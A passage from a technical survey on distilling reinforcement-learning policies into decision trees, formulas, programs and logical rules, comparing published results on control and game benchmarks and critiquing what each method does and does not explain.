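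They compared it with trees distilled from a network and with converted soft decision trees. A soft tree sends each state down all branches at once, with weights that depend on every feature, which makes it easy to train but hard to read. The conversion replaces these weights with ordinary thresholds. The scores below are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Converted soft tree |
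|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 |
| Mountain Car, continuous force | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 |

The distilled trees barely succeeded at the pendulum task, where a rod that hangs still throughout the episode scores about −1,970. SYMPOL's trees were also small, averaging 50 nodes across these tasks, compared with 60 for the distilled trees at depth five and 292 at depth eight.

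When trees have to be small, direct training plausibly works better than imitation. According to *SPOT* (2025), a student imitating a complex policy struggles if no small tree can represent that policy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also describes imitation as a poor use of a small tree's limited capacity. A network may follow a complicated strategy where a simple one would earn nearly as much reward. A small tree trained on reward can adopt the simple strategy instead of reproducing only parts of the complicated one, as it would if it copied the network.

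Still, the table does not show that distillation itself caused the poor scores. The deeper distilled trees matched SYMPOL on Acrobot and Mountain Car and did slightly better on DistShift, a grid world with a fixed layout. Size explains at least part of the gap on the pendulum. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed their distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves and got −207 there, compared with −174 for the network. The details of the procedure also affect the scores. VIPER with five levels scored −200 on LunarLander in one group's experiments and 87 in the other's, although the original networks were about equally good. SYMPOL's −57 lies between the two and is also a poor score for this task.

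Because SYMPOL's tree is itself the policy, reading it can reveal what the agent has failed to learn. On DistShift, the agent has to get past lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Networks failed in the same way, and their training scores did not reveal the problem. After retraining with random positions, the agent reached the goal, and its tree contained rules for recognising it.

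### What pruning costs

Another approach is to distil a policy into a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic began with ten trained networks. Before pruning, their trees earned almost the same return as the networks on Acrobot, cart-pole, Swimmer and both versions of Mountain Car. On LunarLander the tree scored higher than the network (233 against 149). The trees earned much lower returns than the networks on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah (5,023 against 8,898) and Walker2d (1,815 against 3,917).

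They compared three ways of pruning. One caps the depth of the tree, and another stops splitting a node when nearly all its training examples have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the least-visited nodes in batches. After each cut it runs the policy again, and if the return has fallen too far, it undoes the cut and tries smaller batches. All three also merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, which doesn't change the policy's behaviour.

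For the version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the third method produced these trees, among others:

| Leaves | Mean return ± spread | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

Pruning the tree to one thirty-second of its original size thus lowers its return by about an eighth. Oddly, the tree with 32 leaves does better than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that some branches overfit the training data, so removing them can help. The spread within each row is large enough that chance may explain some of the pattern. On most tasks, Ringer and Tokic found a size below which the return dropped sharply. That size was small for cart-pole, where they could cut a tree from eight leaves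 to six without lowering the return.

Pruning guided by return can remove behaviour that the original policy has. A rarely visited branch may be the policy's response to an emergency, and checking return preserves that branch only if the emergency occurs in the test episodes.

### Linear rules and jerky control

An ordinary leaf outputs one fixed action, which suits discrete choices such as "left or right" better than continuous ones such as motor power. When Panda and colleagues replaced the constant in each leaf of a directly trained tree with a linear function of the state, the tree's score rose from 132 to 268 on LunarLander with continuous engine power, and from 78 to 245 on a simulated two-legged walker.

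Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, distil networks into linear rules without a tree. They place a set of centre points among the states, and each state belongs to the nearest centre. This divides the states into cells known as a Voronoi diagram, and each cell has its own linear rule for the action. The method starts with a single cell and repeats three steps:

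1. Fit each cell's linear rule to the original's recorded actions.
2. Among the states far from their cell's centre, find those where the original's Q-function gives the rule's action the lowest value.
3. Group these states into clusters and make the middle of each cluster a new centre.

They ran this 20 times per task and compared it with a version that picks new centres at random:

| Task | Network's return | Return, centres by Q-value | Return, random centres | Cells, by Q-value | Cells, random |
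|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

Using the Q-function mainly reduced the number of cells. It clearly raised the return only on the walker, where both versions' returns stayed far below the network's. Because the two versions ended with different numbers of cells, the comparison cannot separate the effect of better placement from that of slower growth. The selection rule also uses the value of the surrogate's action without subtracting the value the original policy could expect in the same state, whereas the loss behind VIPER does subtract it. A low value may therefore mean either that the surrogate's action is bad or that the car or lander would do badly whatever action it took.

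With a coarser setting, Mountain Car came down to three rules. In the cell around the starting position, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. A car at rest at x = −0.5 gets a force of −0.64 and backs up the left slope. When it returns through x = −0.6 at v = 0.03, the same rule gives +0.74 and speeds it up to the right. A second rule governs the left slope, and on the right slope the force is simply 1. SYMPOL's tree for this task has much the same content: it pushes left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive, with a strength that depends mainly on position.

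In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balanced a pole on a cart with a continuously variable force. They added noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls, and fitted a seven-level tree with constant leaves. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

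The tree earned as much return as the network but moved the cart differently. The network applied small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right. Near upright, a smooth controller answers a tiny lean with a tiny force. But if the tree's leaves on either side of upright output, say, −0.8 and +0.8, even a tiny lean triggers a firm push that carries the pole past upright, and the other leaf then pushes it back. The pole therefore rocked between two angles and never came to rest. Al-Tamari and Kadour put these angles at about ±0.5 radians, but in their set-up an episode fails at ±0.209, so one of the figures must be wrong.

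The reward in this task is one point for every step the pole stays up, so it does not measure the switching. On a real machine, such switching would wear out the motor and gears. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, which they had not yet tried.

### Which features matter

The thresholds in a tree are statements one can check, such as "velocity below zero". A summary of which features matter most is less reliable. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* ranks features by how often they occur.

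In this 2026 paper, the trees have about 1,800 splits per agent, and 18% of those splits test the distance to the nearest target. The number of splits that use a feature is a weak measure of its influence, because a split at the top of a tree affects every state and one near the bottom affects very few.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by choosing among 219 switching actions. It then distilled the network into a tree with 100 leaves, using only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It kept the grid running to the end of 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

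Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the network and the tree by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much each policy's performance dropped. The network depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended most on which elements were connected to which busbar. The tree's ranking would therefore have misled an operator who used it to explain the network. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the connections help determine the loads and shuffling is unreliable when features are related in this way.

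Trees also depend on someone choosing suitable features. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave theirs the sum of the pole's angle and a multiple of its angular velocity as a feature, so that a single threshold could produce a sloping border. Garrido-Merchán tested the effect of such choices in DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. He distilled networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid into trees that received either the absolute coordinates of the agent and the objects or relations, such as whether the agent was facing the key.

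| VIPER tree's features | Median leaves | Return on 8 × 8 | Return on 6 × 6 | Return on 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 14 | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.979 |
| Coordinates | 387 | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |

Trees fitted with plain CART showed the same pattern. A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" describes a different situation once the grid changes size, and a tree can express "next to the door" in terms of coordinates only by listing the cases. However, the relational features already solved much of the task, because they included a built-in search for the shortest path to each object.

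The difficulty is greater with images, because a threshold on the brightness of one pixel rarely means anything by itself, and a ball that can appear anywhere on the screen would need separate tests for each place. Panda and colleagues consider trees unsuitable for such inputs because they would need too many leaves. VIPER's Pong tree avoided the problem because Bastani and colleagues had already converted the image into positions and speeds, and the tree does not explain how the network extracted that information from the pixels.

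## Experiments that distil policies into formulas

A formula can express in a few symbols the sloping borders that trees have to approximate. On cart-pole, the rule "push right if θ + 0.3ω > 0" defines such a border, where θ is the pole's angle and ω is its angular velocity. A formula can also output a torque that varies smoothly with the state. Finding a formula is hard because nobody knows in advance which operations it should contain.

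### A search over expression trees

Symbolic regression looks for the operations and the constants at the same time. It stores each candidate formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations at the joints. The formula 3.2θ + ω looks like this:

```
      +
     / \
    ×   ω
   / \
 3.2   θ
```

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a widely used program for this search. In outline, it works as follows:

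1. Generate a population of short random formulas.
2. Draw a few of them at random and pick one, usually the one that fits the data best.
3. Copy it and change the copy, either by mutation, which alters a piece of the tree, or by crossover, which swaps a branch with another formula.
4. Put the copy in the place of the oldest formula in the population.
5. From time to time, simplify the formulas algebraically and fine-tune their constants with an ordinary numerical optimiser.

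Replacing the oldest formula rather than the worst keeps the search from settling too early on one type of expression. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, which is five in the example. The program keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. The Pareto frontier consists of the kept formulas that are more accurate than every simpler one.

Someone still has to pick one formula from the frontier. A common aid is a score for how much each extra node helps, which *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) defines as

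score = −(change in log error) / (change in number of nodes),

measured from the next shorter formula on the frontier. Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, used this score with a cut-off. They discarded every formula whose error was more than 1.5 times the lowest on the frontier, then took the highest score among the rest. Here is part of one of their frontiers, with the scores worked out from the errors:

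| Nodes | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.03 | over the cut-off |
| 10 | 6.56 | 0.069 |
| 12 | 6.26 | 0.023 |
| 13 | 5.64 | 0.104 |
| 14 | 5.59 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 5.44 | 0.028 |
| 16 | 5.12 | 0.061 |
| 26 | 4.42 | 0.000 |

The cut-off is 1.5 × 4.42 = 6.63, and the 13-node formula is selected. The longest formula has 22% lower error but twice as many nodes.

Compromising between accuracy and length makes a formula easier to read but can make it a worse controller. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) distilled learned training algorithms, rather than policies, into formulas. The formula with the lowest error consistently gave better results in reinforcement learning than the one the program recommended as a compromise.

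### Imitating a policy or searching for a good one

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) wanted controllers that engineers in industry would accept. They used genetic programming, the evolutionary search just described, in two ways. Both started from neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the environment.

For imitation, they trained a policy network inside the learned environment, recorded its actions, and evolved formulas to reproduce them. For direct search, they ran every candidate formula in the learned environment and ranked it by its return, without using the policy network. Their complexity measure gave higher scores to operations that are harder to read (1 for an addition, 2 for a division and 5 for an "if"). They then tested all the policies in the real simulators.

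| Task | Complexity of the network | Formulas from direct search | Formulas from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1,581 | Close to the network from complexity 5 | Almost as good as direct search |
| Cart-pole | 2,471 | Better than the network from complexity 11 | Worse at almost every complexity, and erratic |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | Better than the network from complexity 11 | Broke down |

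The industrial benchmark simulates a plant with random and delayed effects. The policy receives six measurements from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 numbers, and adjusts three controls. On Mountain Car, by contrast, even a formula of complexity 1, which sets the force equal to the car's velocity, got the car to the top of the hill.

Hein and colleagues suspect that the networks beat the formulas in the learned environment partly by exploiting its errors, which gave them no advantage in the real simulator. Short formulas are less able to exploit such errors.

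The comparison was somewhat unfair to imitation because all the training data came from the network's own episodes, as in behaviour cloning. DAgger might have narrowed the gap, but it cannot help if no short formula fits the network.

Ten independent runs of direct search on cart-pole produced formulas with the same variables and nearly the same coefficient ratios. This agreement shows what a good controller for the task needs, but it is not evidence of what the network does.

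### Deep symbolic policy and its pendulum formula

Landajuela and colleagues introduced deep symbolic policy in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021). A recurrent neural network generates formulas one symbol at a time. Each formula then controls the agent for some episodes, and the return is used as the network's reward. The training is "risk-seeking", meaning that it reinforces only the best formulas in each batch, because the user needs one excellent formula rather than a good average.

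With several action dimensions, such as the motors of a walking robot, the method would have to find several good formulas at once. To avoid this, it uses a trained policy network, called the anchor. The search first looks for a formula for one motor while the anchor controls the others. It then fixes that formula and moves on to the next motor, until every motor has a formula. The paper calls this distillation, but the search still scores formulas by return, so it can choose one that moves a motor quite differently from the anchor if the robot walks better.

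The paper reports that its formulas beat seven standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average rank over eight tasks. A later comparison in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts three of the seven ahead of the formulas on average rank. In both comparisons, the formulas perform in the same range as the networks.

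The pendulum has only one motor, so its formula needed no anchor. With θ the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, the torque is

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27.

For a rod that leans by 0.1 radians and is momentarily at rest, the three terms are about −0.71, −1.34 and +0.27. They add up to −1.78, a firm push back towards upright. Each term can be read separately:

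- −7.08 sin θ pushes against the lean.
- The fraction also pushes against the lean while the rod is above horizontal, and its ω part brakes the motion. Below horizontal, cos θ is negative and the signs flip, so the ω part now pushes in the direction of motion and builds up the swing.
- The constant 0.27 is a slight push in one direction.

Near upright, sin θ is almost θ and cos θ is almost 1, so the formula reduces to −20.47θ − 3.12ω + 0.27. Apart from the constant, this is a proportional-derivative controller, one of the oldest designs in control engineering. The coefficient on θ is so large that a motionless rod gets the full torque of 2 once it leans about six degrees.

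When the rod hangs perfectly still, only the constant gets it moving, because every other term is zero. The constant also makes the rod settle about one degree off upright at the top. That lean lowers the return by less than 0.1 over a whole episode, so a search guided by return gains almost nothing by removing it.

The division causes problems near 90 degrees, where cos θ passes through zero. For a motionless rod, the formula gives −774 at 89 degrees and about +760 at 91 degrees. The simulator clips these values to −2 and +2, so the division works as a switch between balancing and swinging. The formula is undefined at exactly 90 degrees, and close to it a tiny measurement error can reverse the full torque. The formula also fails in a modified version of the simulator.

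Guo and colleagues found a pendulum formula without a division:

a = −(4.27 cos θ + 0.62)(1.9 sin θ + 0.42 ω).

The first bracket is positive near the top and negative near the bottom, so this formula also brakes the pendulum when it is high and pushes with its motion when it is low. The bracket changes sign at about 98 degrees but passes smoothly through zero. The formula's return was −151.7, compared with −155.4 for deep symbolic policy. To obtain it, Guo and colleagues trained a network directly on the reward and removed connections until a short expression remained. The network's units are operations such as multiplication and sine. Neither pendulum formula describes a trained network, because neither search used one as a teacher.

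### Formulas for a walking robot

In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) first trained a network for each of four gaits of a simulated four-legged robot (walk, trot, pace and bound), using about 205 hours of simulated experience per gait. They then distilled the networks using ten simulated minutes of data per gait.

Acero and Li used a variant of DAgger in which the network and the surrogate alternate within an episode. At first the network chose every action. By the end it chose one in eight, and the surrogate chose the rest. They say that the distilled gaits were unstable without this gradual handover.

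They fitted three kinds of surrogate: formulas with a complexity of up to 90, sums of many small decision trees, and sums of lookup tables that each cover one or two features. They measured fit by R², the share of variation in the network's actions that a surrogate reproduces on held-out data.

| Gait | Formulas | Sums of trees | Sums of lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
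| Trot | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pace | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bound | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Running alone, the tree and table surrogates completed their episodes and earned slightly more reward than the networks, but the formulas kept the robot going for at most a couple of gait cycles. When the network took every second action, the formulas for pacing and bounding earned 10–12% more reward than the network alone. The network apparently corrected the formulas' errors before they built up, so a test with such frequent help would have made the formulas look like good replacements.

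The formulas revealed little about the gaits. Acero and Li left out any analysis of the formulas because the formulas performed poorly and were long. Their findings about the networks came from the other surrogates. In the sums of trees, for instance, a joint's next position usually depended most on the robot's previous joint commands.

The search may have been too short. It ran for 20 iterations per fit, and Acero and Li expect more iterations to help but found them very time-consuming.

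### Formulas for choosing monomial orderings

Bunch and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to computer algebra. To solve a system of polynomial equations, software often converts it into an equivalent system that is easier to work with, called a Gröbner basis. The conversion requires a rule for ranking monomials, which are products such as x²y. Any valid ranking leads to a correct basis, but some take much longer. The agents set the ranking by giving each variable a weight, and they received a higher reward when the conversion took less computation.

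For distillation, Bunch and colleagues collected over 100 synthetic systems on which the agents did better than standard rankings. They fitted one formula for each of the three weights, with the exponents in the equations as inputs. The chosen formulas had 13, 37 and 40 nodes. The shortest is roughly

w₁ = 0.0056 x₁₅ / (0.418 − (x₄₂ − x₂₁) x₁) + 0.329.

The weights vary so little that small errors don't mean the formulas fit well. A constant of 0.335 already predicts w₁ with a mean squared error of 0.00084, and the 13-node formula lowers this to 0.00056, so it accounts for only a third of the variation, even on the data used to fit it. The 37-node formula for the second weight accounts for 58%. When Bunch and colleagues used the predicted weights to compute bases, the results were better than with the usual default ranking on some systems and worse on others.

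Bunch and colleagues did get one hint from the formulas, which tended to use a small subset of the exponents, as did the decision trees fitted to the same data. They suggest that one could choose a ranking by looking at only a few well-chosen monomials.

They also conclude that the agents exploit geometric structure too complex for a short formula. This may be true, but the experiment cannot show it, because the exact weights seem to be partly arbitrary. On a camera-geometry problem, five training runs produced four different orders of the three variables, and the agents still beat the default ranking in 98% of tests. If many different weights work equally well, a formula fitted to one agent's weights is partly fitting noise. With little more than 100 examples and about 50 inputs, the fit could also easily pick up patterns that do not carry over to new systems.

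### A transformer that writes formulas

Evolutionary search starts from scratch for every policy. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write a policy's formula directly. They generated about 450,000 random formulas, computed the actions each one gives on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover the formula from those inputs and actions. The training required no data from real agents.

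The agents to be explained live on a simulated grid, where they eat grass, age and reproduce. Each has a network with 300 weights that maps eleven inputs to one of five actions: moving left, up, right or down, or staying put. The inputs are the amount of grass and the presence of other agents in each direction, the amount of grass underfoot, and the agent's energy and age. From 5.6 million agents, Wang and colleagues selected 243 that had lived fairly long, had usually chosen the action with the highest energy gain, and had not repeated one action nearly all the time.

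For each of the 243 agents, the researchers recorded the network's actions on 1,024 random inputs. They used half of these to fit formulas of at most 30 symbols and half to test them. The transformer took 0.6 or 4 seconds per agent, depending on how many alternatives it considered while writing the formula. In both settings, its average accuracy was higher than that of a genetic algorithm that was given 45 minutes.

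One agent from a preliminary experiment shows what such a formula can reveal. The transformer described its network as

argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age),

which outputs the position of the largest of the four values. The agent moves left, up or right towards the most grass, unless its age (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) exceeds all three amounts, in which case it moves down. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs, or 99%. It exposes an odd habit, since the agent uses its age where one would expect the amount of grass below. It also suggests that the agent pays almost no attention to other agents or to its own energy.

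Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a short formula describing a trained network. But the test inputs were random numbers, in combinations the agent may rarely meet. For example, an agent that is young throughout the test would almost never move down. The selection also favoured agents that mostly head for food, a habit that a short formula captures easily. Wang and colleagues did not report how long an agent survives when the formula controls it.

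### Tuning on reward

Guo and colleagues list the returns of two kinds of formula side by side. Regression produced the first kind by fitting the recorded actions of a trained network, and deep symbolic policy found the second by maximising return. TD3 is a standard network-based algorithm.

| Task | Formula fitted to actions | Deep symbolic policy | TD3 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 95 | 99 | 94 |
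| Cart-pole | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pendulum | −1,207 | −155 | −155 |
| LunarLander | 56 | 261 | 272 |
| Two-legged walker | −111 | 312 | 314 |

Short formulas can control these tasks, but fitting formulas to recorded actions mostly failed to find them. One reason is compounding errors. Another is that a formula has only a few constants, and each affects the output in every state. Changing a constant to fit one region therefore usually worsens the fit in another, whereas changing one leaf of a tree affects only one region.

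A simplified pendulum shows the effect. Suppose the original policy applies a torque of −20θ, limited to ±2, to a motionless rod at angle θ from upright, and we fit the formula −kθ to it. If the training angles are spread evenly up to one radian on either side of upright, the original torque is at its limit for most of them, and least squares gives k = 3.0. The formula pushes in the same direction as the original policy at every angle, but near upright gravity acts on the rod like a torque of 5θ, so the formula is too weak to hold it up.

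Tuning k on reward solves this quickly, because any value well above 5 can hold the rod, given some damping. But k = 12 and k = 30 give nearly the same return, and the original policy's value was 20. The tuned constant therefore depends on the task and no longer on the original policy. If the tuning also changes the operations in the formula, the two policies may have nothing in common except a good return. Anyone who uses a tuned formula to explain the original policy has to measure the agreement between them again after tuning.

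Some methods try to avoid this trade-off. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use a training loss meant to preserve both fidelity and performance. Another option is to start from a formula that already works. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) studies networks that hedge stock options by deciding how much of the underlying asset to hold. The textbook answer is the Black–Scholes delta, a number between 0 and 1, and the regression fits only a correction to it:

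holding = Black–Scholes delta + g(moneyness, time to maturity, implied volatility), cut off at 0 and 1.

Moneyness compares the option's strike price with the asset's price, and implied volatility is the market's estimate of how much that price will fluctuate. As long as g is small, the hedge remains sensible even if g is poor, and a reader can see directly where the network departs from the textbook hedge. The formulas often preserved the network's results relative to Black–Scholes and improved on them by some measures, but not all.

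## Experiments that distil policies into programs, logical rules and state machines

The pendulum formula from deep symbolic policy needed a division to switch between swinging and balancing. A program can write such a switch as an "if" statement, and it can use earlier readings as well as the current one. But there are far more possible programs than anyone could search, so researchers usually restrict the language in advance.

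### A racing program found near a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, restrict it with a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. They tested this on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the program receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and the acceleration. Their sketch allows "if" conditions that switch between PID controllers, a standard design in engineering. Such a controller compares a sensor reading with a target, and the gap between them is the error:

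action = c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of the last five errors) + c₃ × (previous reading − current reading).

The method, neurally directed program search, looks for good programs near the behaviour of a trained network:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record its sensor readings and actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate those actions, run each on the track, and start from the one with the highest reward.
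3. Let the current program drive a lap. Add its sensor readings to the data, together with the actions the network would have taken.
4. List programs with a structure similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and tune their constants. Pick the program whose actions are closest to the network's.
5. Run the new program on the track, and return to step 3 as long as the reward keeps rising.

Much like DAgger, the third step adds histories that the network would never produce, such as the approach to a wall. In the fourth step, the search compares actions rather than rewards, because reward changes too erratically from one program to the next to guide the search.

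One of the resulting programs controls the acceleration. In ordinary notation it reads:

```
if −0.001 < track position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01 × (sum of (target − rpm) over the last five steps)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, the engine speed and the car's distance from the centre line. If the car is off the centre line and the engine speed is steady at 0.30, the acceleration is about 0.40. If the engine speed has instead been climbing by 0.01 per step, the last term subtracts 0.49 and the result falls slightly below zero, so the program eases off before the engine speed reaches its target. The "if" condition adds only about 0.16 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and nothing otherwise.

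Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. A dash means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

| Controller | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network | 2:07.09 | – |
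| Program found without added histories | – | – |
| Program found without a sketch | – | – |

The full method's programs were 13% slower than the network on the first track and 45% slower on the harder second track. But when Verma and colleagues tried each controller on two tracks it had not trained on, four in all, the programs finished on all four, while the networks crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

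The programs stay on the road on new tracks where the network crashes. This makes them attractive as controllers but weakens them as explanations, because someone studying such a program would not find out why the network crashes. On CG-Speedway-1, the program's steering varied only about a fifth as much as the network's, so it cannot have followed the network's steering closely.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) applies a similar combination of local search and DAgger-style data collection to a pendulum swing-up. The method found simple programs that performed almost as well as their teachers, a trained network and a hand-written controller. A hand-written teacher is a useful check because one can compare the recovered program with the rules that produced the data.

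### Objects and relations in place of pixels

The racing car's sensors came with names, but an Atari network receives only images, whose single pixels mean little to a reader. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore split the policy into stages that a person can inspect. Their agents, called SCoBots, work as follows:

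1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A fixed list of functions computes relations from these properties, including distances along each axis, speed and the name of a colour.
3. A small network learns to play from the relations by reinforcement learning.
4. VIPER distils this small network into a decision tree.

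In the game Skiing, one path through the tree leads to the action "steer right" when the horizontal distance from the player to the left-hand flag exceeds 15 pixels.

Across nine Atari games, the trees scored about as well as networks trained on pixels, or better. But the comparison favoured the trees, because Delfosse and colleagues had removed relations they considered unimportant and, in some games, given the agents extra rewards. In Skiing, agents scored worse than random play without this help and reached human scores with it.

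The tree's teacher also received relations as input, so the tree contains no information about how a network trained on pixels plays, which is what most people would want explained. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) start from a network trained on pixels. They run an object detector on the same images and use genetic programming to fit one formula per action to the network's outputs, with the detected objects as inputs. They then adjust the formulas to improve their performance, so the final formulas may match the network less closely.

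The list of functions determines what a tree can express. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and kept only the properties of single objects, the small networks did clearly worse in one of the nine games, and the trees did clearly worse in six. A network can subtract the paddle's vertical position from the ball's by itself, but a tree needs many threshold tests to approximate the same comparison.

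Some games need concepts that the list lacks. In Ms. Pac-Man, the straight-line distance to a ghost means little if there is a wall in between, and Delfosse and colleagues name mazes as a limit of their approach. The list also limits which flaws people can find. In Pong, the tree tested the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball, which nobody could have seen from the tree if the list had left out the opponent.

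These agents got their objects from the game's memory, which is almost free of errors. Grandien and colleagues replaced this source with a detector that had learned to find objects without labels, and used a rule extractor in place of VIPER. The table gives average scores over five episodes for the configuration that did best with detected objects and rules in each game:

| Policy and source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
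|---|---|---|
| Small network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Small network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Network trained on pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, the rules reduced performance very little when the objects were correct, and most of the loss came from the detector. In Skiing, the detector often labelled trees as the player, so Grandien and colleagues expected it to be too unreliable for an agent to use. The reliability of a rule such as "steer right if the flag is far to the right" depends on the neural network that identifies the flag.

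### Logical rules selected by a trained network

A decision tree for a game with three enemies needs separate tests for each of them. Logical rules avoid this by using variables, so that one rule can cover any enemy. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, developed a method called NUDGE that finds such rules with the help of a trained network. One of their test games, GetOut, requires the agent to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. A rule for this game looks like this:

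right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).

":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and "¬" means "not". Under this rule, the agent goes right if it doesn't have the key and the key is to its right.

The search starts from rules that mention only types of object, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". It adds one condition at a time and gives each new rule R the score

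score(R) = (1/N) Σ_s π(s) · π_R(s),

where π(s) lists the network's action probabilities in state s, and π_R(s) lists those of a policy with R as its only rule. The product is large when both favour the same action. N measures how often the rule's conditions hold in the recorded states, and dividing by it keeps vague rules that almost always apply from winning. The search keeps the best few rules and extends them further. If the network never took a certain action, all rules for that action score the same and the search for them is random.

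Once the rules are selected, NUDGE no longer uses the network. It gives the rules random initial weights and trains those weights on reward, so the finished policy may choose between competing rules differently from the network.

In Loot, a game of matching keys to chests, the weighted rules earned 5.66 on average. The same rules with every weight set to 1 earned 0.51, no better than random play at 0.57. A reader who sees the rules without their weights therefore misses part of the policy. The facts in the rules can also be partly true. For example, the condition "close by" can be true to degree 0.3.

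Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents:

| Changed game | Random play | Neural network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes-C: colour decides which fish is safe, not size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut+: larger world, five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot-C: chests with different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

For the first game, the researchers edited the rules by hand, replacing "is bigger" with "same colour", and they left the rules for the other two games unchanged. A neural network can't be edited this way. As with the racing programs, the readable policy coped with conditions in which networks failed. The rules apply to any key or enemy, but the network evidently learned something narrower, which the rules do not show.

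Delfosse and colleagues state that NUDGE can approximate a network only if someone supplies a rich enough set of predicates, such as "on_right" and "has_key". But the method needs few rules. Its smallest rule sets had five for GetOut, six for 3Fishes and eight for Loot.

### DeRAN: formulas and rules for a mobile network

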